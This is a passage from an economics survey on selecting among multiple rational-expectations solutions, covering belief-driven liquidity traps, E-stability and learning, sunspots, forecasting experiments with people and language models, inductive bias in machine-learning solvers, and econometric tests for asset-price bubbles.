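A limit on how long the trap can last also removes the extra solutions. In the two-equation example, suppose everyone knows that inflation will be 2% in period 9. The interest rate in period 8 must then be 3%, and the bank sets that rate only if inflation in period 8 is 2%. The same reasoning applies to period 7 and every earlier period, so the path that starts at 1.9% is impossible.

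*A Step Towards a Solution to the Confidence-Driven Liquidity Trap Morass* (Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup, 2026) applies this idea to the New Keynesian model. A fall in demand continues from one quarter to the next with probability p, and in the usual version it can last for any length of time. If p exceeds a threshold, 0.75 with the paper's parameter values, a small fall in demand has two MSV solutions, one with a zero interest rate and one without, and a large fall has none. Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup add a latest date by which demand must recover. Working backward from that date, they prove that exactly one path exists for any p and any size of shock they consider.

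The proof takes the final steady state as given. One path leads back to the target and another to the low steady state, and the proof doesn't show which path people will expect. It also covers only a single shock, so it does not exclude recurring sunspots, as Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup acknowledge.

The latest date can also matter a great deal. If p is above the threshold and the shock is large, the initial fall in inflation grows without limit as that date gets later. Models that fail the forward convergence test have the same problem. The result is therefore most useful for a recession that people expect to end by a fairly definite date, and less useful for a trap with no foreseeable end.

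Which policies help in a trap can depend on whether beliefs or fundamentals caused it. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn found that government spending reduces private consumption in a belief-driven trap but raises it in the usual model, where weak demand causes the trap.

### Evidence from Japan and the United States

From the late 1990s, Japan had interest rates near the zero lower bound (ZLB) and inflation of about −1%. These numbers look like the low steady state, but a series of bad shocks near the target could also have produced them. *Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB* (Aruoba, Cuba-Borda and Schorfheide, 2016) shows that the two explanations imply different movements in inflation.

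Suppose that the real return lenders require rises by one point and that 70% of the increase carries over from each period to the next. Near the target, with a policy response of 1.5, inflation rises by about 0.9 points. In the trap, inflation falls by one point, because the nominal interest rate stays at zero and the real return can rise only if inflation falls.

Aruoba and colleagues built a larger model in which a sunspot moves the economy between the two regimes. They estimated its parameters from data that predate the zero interest rates, then calculated how likely each regime was in later periods. Combining four versions of the model, they concluded that Japan entered the deflation regime in 1999 and stayed there until the end of their sample. They also concluded that the United States remained in the target regime when its interest rates were near zero after 2008, except possibly in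 early 2009. For each country, only three of the four versions gave this result. They examined only one of the many possible sunspot solutions because computing them all was not feasible.

Other research compares the belief-driven explanation with secular stagnation, a lasting weakness of demand that keeps the required real return low. Cuba-Borda and Singh (2020), in *Understanding Persistent ZLB*, used Japanese data from 1998 to 2012 and found that policymakers at the time would have had considerable difficulty telling which explanation was right. The published version, Cuba-Borda and Singh (2024), extended the data to 2019 and found that the belief-driven explanation fitted better. Inflation and output growth in Japan tended to move in opposite directions. Their model of a belief-driven trap can reproduce this pattern, while secular stagnation implies that the two move together.

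These studies make a belief-driven trap a plausible but not established explanation for Japan's experience. They compare particular models over one long episode, and another explanation based on fundamentals might fit equally well. They still give economists a practical reason to look beyond the steady state a central bank is aiming for.

### A checklist for finding distant solutions

1. **Find all the steady states.** Set every variable to a constant in the original nonlinear equations and solve them. Keep limits such as the zero floor on interest rates, and include extreme cases such as worthless money.
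2. **Count the roots at each steady state.** Too few unstable roots mean that many paths lead there and that sunspots are possible nearby.
3. **Follow the paths between them.** Start the jump variables slightly above and below each steady state, and use the nonlinear equations to see whether the path settles, cycles, explodes or becomes impossible. In a large model this can test only some of the possible starting points, so finding no other solution doesn't prove that none exists.
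4. **Check the bounds and terminal conditions.** Quantities such as real money holdings must not become negative at any date, and the present value of households' wealth must approach zero in the distant future. The second condition depends on taxes, so repeat the check for each fiscal policy under consideration.
5. **Test each policy meant to exclude a path.** Work out what the government would do at every date on that path, and whether this rules the path out or only ends the episode.

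## Checking which solution learners reach

The people whose forecasts drive the outcome may not reach the solution that an economist's rule selects. They begin with a rough forecasting rule and revise it when its predictions fail, which may lead them to that solution, a different one or none. A solution is expectationally stable (E-stable) if people who start near it and revise their forecasting rule from its errors would converge to it. George Evans developed this test in a series of articles in the 1980s.

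### The steps of the test

The equation

y(t) = a + b E[y(t+1)],

where a is now a constant and b measures the effect of expectations, is simple enough to test by hand:

1. Write down the rule that people use to forecast. Here they believe that y always stays close to some number m, so they expect m next period.
2. Work out what happens if they believe this. The actual value is a + bm.
3. Move the belief part of the way from m toward a + bm, and repeat.
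4. Check whether the belief approaches the solution, a/(1 − b). It does if b is below 1, and it moves away if b is above 1.

Suppose a = 10 and b = 0.5, so the solution is 20. If people expect 30, the actual value is 25. If they then repeatedly move their expectation halfway toward the actual value, it falls to 27.5, then 25.6, and eventually to 20. If a = −10 and b = 1.5, the solution is still 20, but an expectation of 30 now produces 35. The same halfway revisions raise the expectation to 32.5, then 35.6, and further and further from 20.

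The number b is the derivative of the actual value with respect to the believed value. When learners estimate several coefficients, the derivatives form a matrix whose eigenvalues must all have real parts below 1.

The size of each revision matters when b is strongly negative. With a = 60 and b = −2, the solution is again 20, and an expectation of 30 produces 0. If people adopt each new value completely, their expectation goes from 30 to 0, then to 60 and −60. If they move only a tenth of the way each time, it goes from 30 to 27, then to 24.9, and eventually settles at 20. Evans's original version of the test used complete revisions, but economists now use small ones because they resemble how regression estimates change. For example, adding one observation to 100 changes an average by only about a hundredth of the latest error.

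Economists call repeated estimation of this kind least-squares learning. McCallum notes that in most models without explosive paths, it converges to a solution exactly when that solution is E-stable. Developers create a similar loop when they keep retraining a deployed model on data that its predictions have influenced.

The result also depends on what people try to estimate. In the earlier equation y(t) = 0.8 E[y(t+1)] + 0.3 y(t−1), people who know that y averages zero can learn the MSV factor of 0.5, because a small error in the believed factor produces an actual error only two-thirds as large. If they also have to estimate a constant, they can't learn the MSV solution, because near it a believed constant of 0.3 produces an actual constant of 0.4, and the error grows by a third each time. Reducing the coefficient on y(t−1) from 0.3 to 0.1 makes both the factor and the constant learnable.

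### Where learning agrees with the root count

In the equation without a lag, the root count and the learning test use different cutoffs for b:

| Value of b | Bounded solutions | Is the MSV solution E-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | One | Yes |
| Above 1 | Infinitely many | No |
| Below −1 | Infinitely many | Yes |

The two-equation model of the Taylor principle has this form, with b equal to 1/φ, where φ is the central bank's response. If φ is 1.5 and people expect inflation to be 1 point off target, it ends up 0.67 points off, and they learn to expect inflation at the target. If φ is 0.5, it ends up 2 points off, and their beliefs move further from the target.

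This supports McCallum's proposal to exclude explosive inflation because people could not learn to expect it. Suppose φ is 1.5 and people forecast from last period's inflation, believing that it grows by a factor g each period. The actual factor is then g²/1.5. If people believe g is exactly 1.5, they are right. If they believe it is 1.45, the actual factor is 1.40. When they update their belief to 1.40, the factor falls to 1.31, and the explosion fades. If they start at 1.55, the factor rises to 1.60 and then 1.71. People therefore cannot settle on the explosive solution, but a slight overestimate leads to even faster inflation instead of a return to the target.

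McCallum (2006), in *E-Stability vis-a-vis Determinacy Results for a Broad Class of Linear Rational Expectations*, extended the comparison to nearly all the linear models that standard software can solve. Under mild technical conditions, if exactly one solution is bounded and people can use current data, that solution is E-stable. The converse fails, as he illustrates with

x(t) = a₁ E[x(t+1)] + a₂ E[x(t+2)] + c x(t−1) + shock.

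| a₁ | a₂ | c | Bounded solutions of the fundamental form | Which of them people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | One | That one |
| −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Two | The MSV solution |
| 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.1 | Two | Neither |
| 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.1 | Two | The other solution |

McCallum argues that indeterminacy may not matter in practice in cases like the second row, because learners can reach only one of the solutions he compares. But his comparison leaves out sunspot solutions, so it does not rule out that learners could reach one of those.

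Whether learners have current data also matters. The equation x(t) = a + b E[x(t)] + noise, in which people form the expectation one period earlier, has a single bounded solution for any b except 1. Learners who have only past data reach that solution only when b is below 1. Muth's market meets this condition because a higher expected price lowers the actual price, which makes b negative.

In 1999 McCallum treated E-stability as a hypothesis about behavior, and doubted that people actually revise their expectations in the particular way it assumes. He added that a bubble solution would still be a bubble solution even if learners reached it. By 2006, however, he regarded learnability as necessary for a solution to be plausible. Least-squares learners have ever more data, an unchanging economy and a correctly specified regression, so a solution they cannot find even with these advantages is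 unlikely to occur. This is a good reason to doubt an unlearnable solution, but a weaker reason to expect a learnable one, because actual forecasters lack these advantages.

### Counterexamples and their assumptions

Evans and Seppo Honkapohja published an example in 1992 in which people can learn a bubble solution but not the MSV solution. The price level in it follows

p(t) = d p(t−1) + h E[p(t) − p(t+1)] + shock,

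where people form expectations from last period's data. The MSV solution is unlearnable if h exceeds 1 and d is positive. McCallum objected that h could exceed 1 only if the real value of people's money had an implausibly large effect on production. A positive d also means that the central bank expands the money stock after prices have been high, which he called perverse.

His more general reply was to restrict the models themselves. In an equation with a constant, an expectation and a lag, the average value of y is the constant divided by 1 − b − c, where c is the coefficient on the lag. As b + c passes 1, this average jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. McCallum considers a model well formulated only if b + c is below 1, the side of the jump that includes b = c = 0. With this and a similar restriction on the effect of shocks, he proved that the MSV solution is always E-stable in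 two common classes of one-variable models.

This proof depends heavily on the restriction. Without a lag, the restriction requires b to be below 1, which is exactly the condition for E-stability, so it rules out every case in which the MSV solution would not be E-stable. In the money-demand model, too, the MSV solution stops being learnable at μ = 1, where the effect of the shock jumps.

Excluding these cases is reasonable if they describe nothing real, but a central bank can choose a response φ of 0.5, which makes b equal to 2. The estimate of 0.83 for the Federal Reserve before 1979 would make b equal to 1.2. An economist who calls such a model badly formulated still doesn't know what people would learn to expect under that policy.

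Some models also have more than one learnable solution. Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria*, studied equations with forecasts up to two periods ahead. One of their examples is

y(t) = y(t−1) − 3.54 E[y(t)] + 6.67 E[y(t+1)] − 3.17 E[y(t+2)] + shock.

The model has three bounded solutions without sunspots, in which y keeps 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of its previous value. People can learn the 0.5 and 0.9 solutions but not the 0.7 solution. Evans and Honkapohja ran 1,000 simulations in which learners began with an estimate of 0.7. After 50 periods, the estimates showed little pattern. After 10,000 periods, 42% were within 0.05 of 0.5 and 27% were within 0.05 of 0.9.

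The MSV solution is 0.5, because only that factor goes to zero as the coefficient on y(t−1) does. Learners often reached it, but random shocks led many to the other solution. McCallum's proof doesn't cover equations with forecasts two periods ahead, and the obvious extension of his restriction would not exclude this example, because the coefficients add up to 0.95. Convergence is also slow. If each period is a quarter, 10,000 periods would be 2,500 years, although Evans and Honkapohja note that a period could be much shorter.

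They found similar cases in a model of an open economy, where the result depended on policy and trade:

| Response of money to past inflation | Effect of competitiveness on demand | Factors in the three solutions | Learnable factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.384, 1.043, 1.250 | 0.384 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.512, 0.898, 1.067 | 1.067 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.716, 0.772, 0.989 | 0.716 and 0.989 |

In the second row, the only solution people can learn is explosive, even though two others are bounded. The negative effect of competitiveness could arise in a country that depends heavily on an imported raw material and whose exports respond little to price. Evans and Honkapohja call these parameter values "somewhat extreme". They also proved that if expectations have weak enough effects and the coefficient on the lag lies between −1 and 1, one solution of this form is bounded and it is the only learnable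 one. This result fits McCallum's argument from continuity, which is also least persuasive where expectations have strong effects.

### Learning to believe in a sunspot

Learners can also converge to a solution driven by a sunspot. Woodford (1990), in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, showed this in a monetary economy with overlapping generations and several equilibria. Under certain conditions, as people in his model revise their forecasts, the economy can converge to an equilibrium in which the sunspot has an important effect, even if they did not initially believe it had one.

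The equation y(t) = −2 E[y(t+1)] shows how a belief in a sunspot can survive learning. Let the sunspot s follow s(t) = −0.5 s(t−1) + e(t), where e is unpredictable noise, and suppose people believe that

y(t) = m + θ s(t).

They then expect m − 0.5θ s(t) for next period, so the actual value is −2m + θ s(t). If m is 1, the actual average is −2, and small revisions bring the believed average back to zero. But the actual θ equals the θ people believe in. If they think the sunspot raises y by 3 units, it does, and they have no error to correct.

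Whether people learn this sunspot solution depends on which variables they use to forecast y. They keep it if they track s, but lose it if they forecast y from its own previous value and the noise e, using a factor g. The solution requires g = −0.5, but when people believe the factor is g, the actual factor is −2g². If they believe it is −0.49, the actual factor is −0.48. Believing −0.48 then produces −0.46, and their belief moves toward zero.

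In *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, Evans and McGough (2007) generalize the description in terms of s, which they call a common factor representation. They find that if sunspots that switch between a few states are learnable, all sunspots are learnable when people use this representation. Evans and McGough show in *Stable Sunspot Solutions in Models with Predetermined Variables* that when the model has a lagged variable, learnable sunspots exist for only some parameter values. The coin-toss solutions of y(t) = 2 E[y(t+1)] are not learnable under either description, because any error in the believed average doubles.

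Some monetary policy rules also lead to learnable sunspot solutions, as Evans and McGough found in *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning*. They examined models with interest rates that adjust gradually and with both lagged and expected inflation.

Evans and Honkapohja tested how easily such beliefs break down. In one simulation, learners began with a sunspot coefficient of 0.5 and still estimated 0.495 after 40,000 periods. But when their regression included one extra lag of y, their estimates moved away from that family of solutions. Evans and Honkapohja call a solution weakly E-stable if it survives errors in the coefficients it uses, and strongly E-stable if it also survives the addition of irrelevant variables. In their class of models, sunspot solutions are never strongly E-stable.

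This gives some support to McCallum's preference for few variables, but it is not decisive, since people may never add the variable that would undermine the belief. Evans and Honkapohja also point out that some models have no strongly E-stable solution, so requiring strong E-stability could rule out every solution.

### Forecasting experiments with people and language models

Laboratory experiments test whether people revise their forecasts in this way. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants predict a price, a computer calculates the actual price from their predictions, and participants earn more when their errors are smaller. Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra compared two versions in 2009. Each market had six participants and ran for 50 periods. Apart from a small random shock, the price was

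60 − 0.95 × (average forecast − 60) with negative feedback, and

60 + 0.95 × (average forecast − 60) with positive feedback.

Markets with negative feedback resemble Muth's, where a high expected price leads to more supply. Prices in these markets settled near 60 within a few periods. Markets with positive feedback resemble asset markets, where people pay more if they expect a high price. Participants in these markets soon agreed with one another, but often on a price well away from 60, and prices in many of the markets went through long, slow swings.

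Both versions have the same single rational expectations solution, a price of 60, which is E-stable in both. The swings were therefore not a second solution that economists had failed to exclude. E-stability shows where beliefs converge, but not how quickly. If people forecast with the average of all past prices and start 10 points too high, more than 8 points of the error remain after 50 periods with positive feedback, but almost none remains with negative feedback. Many participants also extrapolated recent trends, which least-squares learners of a constant would not do. In a 2008 asset-pricing experiment, Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and Henk van de Velden found that such extrapolation produced large bubbles in most markets.

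Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Hommes repeated this kind of experiment in 2025 with language models as the forecasters. Like people, the models did not strictly follow rational expectations. When they were given the three previous periods and set to produce varied answers, they reproduced the broad difference between positive and negative feedback. Their forecasts varied less than people's. The result depended on these settings, so it doesn't establish how language models would forecast in actual markets.

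### Machine learning solvers as an unintended selection rule

Programs that solve economic models can also select a solution without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes methods that train a neural network until its output satisfies a model's equations as closely as possible. *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics* (Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that economists often omit the transversality condition from this training. A bubble path then satisfies the training objective just as well as the fundamental path.

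Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues tested which price path the programs find in their asset model. The required return is 10% and the payout falls gradually from 1 toward 0.1, so the fundamental price falls from 4 toward 1. They trained a neural network and a kernel method, which builds a path out of simple curves, on whole-numbered dates from 0 to 30. Both found the fundamental price almost exactly and stayed close to it up to date 40.

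These programs can fit the same equations in many ways because they have more adjustable numbers than training points. Standard training methods tend to reach the fit with the smallest norm, a mathematical measure of size. This preference among equally good fits is called an inductive bias. If the norm adds up the squared slope of a path, explosive paths have a large norm, so training tends to avoid them.

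The theory covers models without random shocks, in continuous time, with known starting values for the predetermined variables and a condition on the distant future for the jump variables. Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues prove that the kernel method approaches the smallest-norm solution as the training dates become denser. For neural networks, they rely on experiments and related research about training.

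They also tested the kernel method on a growth model with two steady states, and it led to the correct one from all 70 starting points. They explain that the path to the wrong steady state is steeper and therefore has a larger norm. It is still an open question whether the results extend to models with random shocks or with inequality constraints, such as borrowing limits.

Their argument that the smallest norm excludes the bubble has a gap. It relies on the triangle inequality, which shows only that the norm of the total price is at most the norm of the fundamental price plus that of the bubble. Adding a bubble could therefore still lower the norm, and in their own example it does. Between dates 0 and 30, the path with the smallest total squared slope starts at 4.03 instead of 4 and ends at about 1.58 instead of 1.01, because a small rising bubble partly offsets the falling fundamental price.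 This cannot happen over an unlimited horizon, where any bubble makes the total squared slope infinite. The kernel method also penalizes changes in slope, and its measured errors were small, but a flat path is still not necessarily the fundamental one.

The difference is clearer in the earlier model with a liquidity trap. Inflation is constant in both of its steady states, at 2% and −1%, so a preference for flat paths doesn't distinguish between them. A preference for numbers close to zero would select −1%, the trap. If the programmer measured inflation as a deviation from the 2% target, the same preference would select the target. The answer would depend on how inflation is measured, which has nothing to do with the fundamentals. A scoring rule can also favor certain forecasts, but its designer can at least see which ones.

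Small errors in solving the equations don't show which solution a learner has selected. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (Žemlička, 2025) reports mean errors below 0.2% in three complicated models. This is good evidence that the network solved the equations, but a bubble or sunspot solution could have errors just as small.

Žemlička's method restricts what a solution can depend on, because the network's main inputs are recent shocks to fundamentals. A coin toss cannot affect the output unless someone adds it as an input. But the two bounded solutions of y(t) = 0.8 E[y(t+1)] + 0.3 y(t−1) + shock depend on the same past shocks and differ only in how large the effects are and how quickly they fade. A programmer who wants the fundamental solution therefore has to impose a condition that distinguishes it, such as the no-bubble condition. Retraining the network with different units or a different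 norm is a useful check, because if the answer changes, the equations did not determine it.

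## Testing data for a bubble component

Economists can test McCallum's view that actual markets are free of bubbles, but they can't observe a bubble component directly. In the asset model, an economist would see a price of 110 and a payout of 5, and would have to calculate the fundamental value of 100 before attributing the other 10 to a bubble. The calculation depends on assumptions about the payouts buyers expect and the return they require. If either assumption is wrong, the error ends up in the remainder and looks like a bubble.

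Most tests start from the null hypothesis that the price contains no bubble and reject it only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Gürkaynak (2005), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, points out that the tests combine this hypothesis with a simple model of fundamentals, so a rejection may mean only that the model is wrong.

### The German hyperinflation

Robert Flood and Peter Garber published the first test for a bubble component in 1980, using data from the German hyperinflation. German prices rose at an accelerating rate until late 1923, either entirely because the government printed money ever faster or partly because people expected prices to accelerate. Flood and Garber used Cagan's money-demand equation, in which a bubble component grows by a quarter each period if α is −4. They assumed that the money supply did not respond to prices, tested whether the bubble's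 starting value differed from zero, and found no evidence that it did.

Edwin Burmeister and Kent Wall found evidence of a bubble in the same episode in 1982, and again in 1987, when they let money growth respond to expected inflation. In all these tests, if a bubble exists, the last few months dominate the estimates, and the usual theory of sampling errors no longer applies.

Casella (1989), in *Testing for Rational Bubbles with Exogenous or Endogenous Fundamentals*, avoided this difficulty with a comparison that West (1987) had devised for share prices. She estimated α in two ways from monthly data for May 1920 to June 1923. The direct estimate uses only the money-demand equation, which holds with or without a bubble. For the other estimate, she added a model of money growth and calculated expected inflation from it, assuming there is no bubble. The two estimates should differ if there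 is a bubble.

Both estimates use earlier data as instruments to isolate the predictable part of inflation or money growth. Standard errors are in brackets in the table. A test statistic above 3.84 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

| Does money respond to prices? | Instruments for the direct estimate | Direct estimate of α | No-bubble estimate of α | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
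| No | Past money growth | −0.75 (0.69) | −0.87 (0.21) | 0.04 |
| No | Past money growth and inflation | 0.15 (0.22) | −0.87 (0.21) | 150 |
| Possibly | Past money growth | −0.75 (0.69) | −0.83 (0.26) | 0.02 |

The second row, which seems to be strong evidence of a bubble, also assumes that money did not respond to prices. However, Casella found that unexpected changes in money and in prices were closely related. Once she allowed money to respond to prices, past inflation was no longer a valid instrument, and she could not reject the hypothesis of no bubble.

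This is weak evidence against a bubble, because the direct estimate in the last row is so imprecise that it would have had to differ from the other estimate by about 1.25 to produce a rejection. The test also did not detect a bubble in the first row, where money does not respond, so the change of instruments matters at least as much as the change of assumption.

### Two estimates of what a dividend is worth

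West's original test, on annual American share prices, has four steps:

1. Estimate the required return from this year's price and next year's price plus dividend. A bubble does not distort this estimate, because a buyer who pays 110 for the asset in the earlier example also earns 5%.
2. Estimate how long changes in dividends last. Suppose that a fraction φ of any deviation from normal survives into the next year.
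3. Calculate how much the fundamental price should rise when the dividend is one unit above normal. If r is the required return, the answer is φ/(1 + r − φ). With φ = 0.9 and r = 5%, it is 6.
4. Measure how much actual prices rise with dividends, and compare.

If actual prices rise by 9 for each unit of dividends, the excess could be a bubble that tends to be large when dividends are high. The test cannot detect a bubble that is unrelated to dividends.

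West usually rejected the hypothesis of no bubble, but the calculation in step 3 is very sensitive to φ. If φ is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the fundamental price should rise by 9.5, which more than explains the 9. With a century of annual data, an estimate of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so an error of 0.05 would not be unusual. Hashem Dezhbakhsh and Asli Demirgüç-Kunt argued in 1990 that West's procedure rejects too often in samples of realistic size. With tests designed for small samples, they found no evidence of a bubble.

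Step 1 also assumes a constant required return. When West let it vary, one version of his test no longer gave evidence of a bubble. Flood, Hodrick and Kaplan (1986), *An Evaluation of Recent Evidence on Stock Market Bubbles*, re-examined West's findings. Gürkaynak describes their later check of the return equation over two years instead of one. If the equation holds for every year, it must also hold over two years together. They reproduced West's results over one year but rejected the equation over two, which suggests that the model of required returns was wrong.

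Robert Shiller showed in 1981 that American share prices varied far more than the discounted value of the dividends that companies went on to pay, and some economists suspected bubbles. The calculation requires a value for all the dividends after the data end, and later researchers improved the test by using the last observed price. That price already includes any bubble, so the improved test cannot detect a rational bubble. In the asset example, the price after 20 years is about 126.5. Discounting that price and 20 payouts of 5 gives exactly 110, the initial price with the bubble. Excess volatility in this version of the test must therefore have some other cause.

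### Growth that differencing cannot remove

Diba and Grossman (1985), in *Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices?*, looked instead for the distinctive growth of a bubble. Many economic series wander without returning to a fixed average, but their year-to-year changes are stationary, meaning they fluctuate around a constant average by a constant typical amount. The changes in a bubble are not stationary. If a bubble starts at 10 and grows by 5% a year, its first yearly change is 0.50, and the changes also grow by 5% a year, as do the changes in those changes.

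If there is no bubble, share prices should become stationary after the same number of rounds of differencing as dividends. In the version of the test they published in 1988, Diba and Grossman found that one round was enough for both. They also tested for cointegration, which means that two wandering series stay close to a fixed relationship. Without a bubble, the price minus the ratio of the dividend to the required return should be stationary. They found strong evidence of such a relationship and concluded that American share prices contained no bubble.

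Diba and Grossman regarded a pass as proof that no bubble existed, but a failure could have meant that some fundamental they had not measured was less stable than dividends. The proof relied on another of their results, that a rational bubble cannot start after the first day of trading. If the bubble is zero today, its expected value tomorrow is also zero, and since it can never be negative, it must be zero with certainty. They inferred that a bubble cannot burst completely and begin again.

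George Evans found the gap in this argument. A bubble can shrink to a small positive amount and then grow again without ever reaching zero. His 1991 paper *Pitfalls in Testing for Explosive Bubbles in Asset Prices* describes a bubble that grows slowly while it is small. Above a threshold, it grows faster but may collapse in any year.

Suppose the bubble is 2, the required return is 5%, and the probability of survival is 0.85. The bubble grows to 2.38 if it survives and falls to 0.5 if it collapses. Its expected value is 0.85 × 2.38 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 2.10, which gives buyers the 5% return they require.

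Evans simulated prices with such bubbles and applied Diba and Grossman's tests. When the probability of survival was close to 1, the tests worked well. At 0.95, where a period of fast growth lasts 20 years on average, they missed the bubble more often than not. Below 0.75 they almost never found it. Each collapse brings the price back toward dividends, so over a long sample the two always seem to return to a normal relationship. Diba and Grossman's result therefore excludes a bubble that keeps growing throughout the sample, but not one that collapses from time to time.

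Some researchers responded with tests that let prices switch between a growing and a collapsing regime. In 1998, Simon van Norden and Robert Vigfusson applied two of these tests to the same American share index. The test with constant switching probabilities suggested bubbles, but the one in which the probabilities depended on the size of the bubble did not.

### Dating explosive episodes

A collapse hides a bubble only if the test includes the collapse. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, therefore test many shorter periods separately. Their procedure is as follows:

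1. Divide the share price by dividends, and call the ratio y.
2. Choose a period and estimate y(t) − y(t−1) = c + βy(t−1) + noise. If β is zero, y is a random walk. If β is negative, y tends to return to an average, and if it is positive, y moves away at an accelerating rate.
3. For each month, repeat the estimate for every period that ends in that month and exceeds a minimum length. Keep the largest value of β relative to its standard error.
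4. Simulate random walks to find the value that this statistic exceeds only 5% of the time. An episode begins when the actual statistic rises above that value and ends when it falls back below.

They applied it to the S&P 500 index from January 1871 to December 2010, a total of 1,680 months, with a minimum period of 36 months. This requires about 1.35 million regressions. The largest statistic was 4.21, well above the 3.31 that a random walk would exceed only 1% of the time. They dated these episodes after 1900:

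| Episode | Dates | Price relative to dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Banking panic | September 1907 to February 1908 | Falling |
| Crash of 1917 | August 1917 to April 1918 | Falling |
| Boom before the Great Crash | November 1928 to September 1929 | Rising |
| Post-war boom | September 1954 to April 1956 | Rising |
| Boom before Black Monday | March 1986 to September 1987 | Rising |
| Dot-com boom | July 1995 to August 2001 | Rising, then falling |
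| Subprime mortgage crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 | Falling |

They also found several shorter episodes, including the crash of 1974. In simulations with 400 months of data, the procedure detected the bubbles Evans described 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% for an earlier version by Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu in which every period starts with the first observation. On the actual index, the earlier version found only the dot-com boom and a recovery in 1879 and 1880.

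The table shows why an explosive episode is not necessarily a bubble. The procedure detects crashes as well as booms, because an accelerating fall also gives a positive β. A fall may be the end of a bubble, but it cannot be the growing component in the theory, because a rational bubble is never negative.

The dates are also less certain than the overall result. In step 4 each month has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if the ratio were a random walk throughout, the procedure would mark about 80 months on average. These false alarms would often come in runs, because neighboring months share most of their data. Phillips and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring very short episodes. When they required an episode to last more than a year, only the booms of the 1950s, 1980s and 1990s remained.

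Even a genuine explosive rise may come from fundamentals. The fundamental price of a share is roughly next year's dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate of dividends. Suppose that dividends grow by 2% a year and the required return falls from 5% to 3% by a quarter of a percentage point each year, with buyers taking each fall to be permanent. The price-dividend ratio then rises from 33 to 36, 40, 44, 50, 57, 67, 80 and finally 100. Its growth accelerates from 9% in the first year to 25% in the last, without any bubble. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a changing required return can have this effect, and they call what they detect "exuberance", whatever its origin.

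### Bubbles and unobserved fundamentals

A better statistical method cannot solve this last problem. Hamilton and Whiteman (1985), in *The observable implications of self-fulfilling expectations*, argued that an economist can always reinterpret an apparent bubble as the effect of a fundamental that buyers knew about but the economist did not observe.

The asset that sells for 110 illustrates their argument. Suppose there is no bubble, but buyers know that a legal settlement will pay each owner an extra 26.5 in 20 years. Discounted at 5%, the settlement is worth 10 today, 10.50 next year and so on. Until it pays, the price follows the same path as with a bubble. An economist who knows only about the yearly payout of 5 would conclude that there was a bubble.

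The settlement claim can also mimic a bubble that bursts. If the settlement is worth 218 and there is a 10% chance each year that the courts reject the claim, the claim is again worth 10 today. Its value grows by almost 17% a year while it survives and drops to zero if it fails, just like the bubble that survives with probability 0.9. The claim has an 88% chance of failing before it pays anything, so the economist would usually observe a boom and a crash with no payout to explain them. Economists call this a peso problem, meaning that prices reflect an important event that people thought possible but never happened in the data.

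Diba and Grossman's test assumes that unobserved fundamentals are no less stable than dividends. The value of the settlement violates that assumption, and data on prices and dividends cannot show whether it holds. Other evidence can sometimes help. For example, the prospect of a currency reform in Germany could have affected prices much as the settlement does. Casella reports that several researchers who estimated its likelihood separately agree that people gave it almost no chance before mid-August 1923, so she ends her data in June.

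Required returns are harder to check because nobody observes them directly. In 1992, John Cochrane asked whether any plausible pattern of changing required returns could explain the movements of American share prices relative to dividends. He found one that could, so those movements can be explained without a bubble, though this does not prove that required returns followed that pattern.

Bubbles are particularly hard to test for in shares in new industries, since most of their value lies in profits that nobody can yet measure. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2006 that uncertainty about future growth could justify the high prices of technology shares in the late 1990s. With a required return of 5% and certain dividend growth of 2%, a share is worth 33 times its dividend. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 0% or 4% for ever, which still averages 2%. The share would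 be worth 20 times its dividend at 0% and 100 times at 4%, so it is now worth 60 times. If growth then turns out to be 0%, the price falls by two-thirds, which in hindsight would look like a burst bubble.

### Bubbles driven by dividends

Froot and Obstfeld's intrinsic bubbles make the two explanations even harder to separate. In the earlier example, the price was 25.8D + bD², where D is the dividend. The bubble term, bD², depends only on dividends, so no separate sunspot or time trend can reveal it.

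Their null hypothesis is that the price-dividend ratio is constant apart from noise. If b is positive, the ratio rises with the dividend. They found strong evidence of this pattern in American share prices, but warned that a bubble was only one coherent explanation among others.

If b is 1, the ratio is 30.8 when the dividend is 5 and 35.8 when it is 10. Buyers would pay the same prices without a bubble if they expected dividends to grow permanently by 1.9% a year in the first case and 2.3% in the second, instead of the model's 1.3%. Dividends in the example vary so much that an estimate of their average growth from a century of data would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to show which of these beliefs was reasonable.

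John Driffill and Martin Sola gave a concrete example of this objection in 1998. They showed that American dividends did not follow the unchanging random walk that Froot and Obstfeld had assumed, and instead let dividends alternate between two regimes with different average growth and volatility. A model with these regimes and no bubble fitted share prices about as well as a model with an intrinsic bubble and no regimes. When they included both, the bubble improved the fit only a little.

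In 1997, Yangru Wu tried to measure the bubble itself by treating it as an unobserved variable that grows on average at the required return. His estimates accounted for much of the movement in share prices, but they were often negative. Gürkaynak notes that they must therefore have reflected other errors in the model.

### Comparing perpetual and very long ownership

An economist can avoid modelling fundamentals by comparing two assets that share them. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel did this in 2016 with freehold and leasehold homes in Britain and Singapore. A freeholder owns the property for ever, while a leaseholder has the same use of it for a fixed number of years before it returns to the freeholder. Many of these leases have more than 700 years left.

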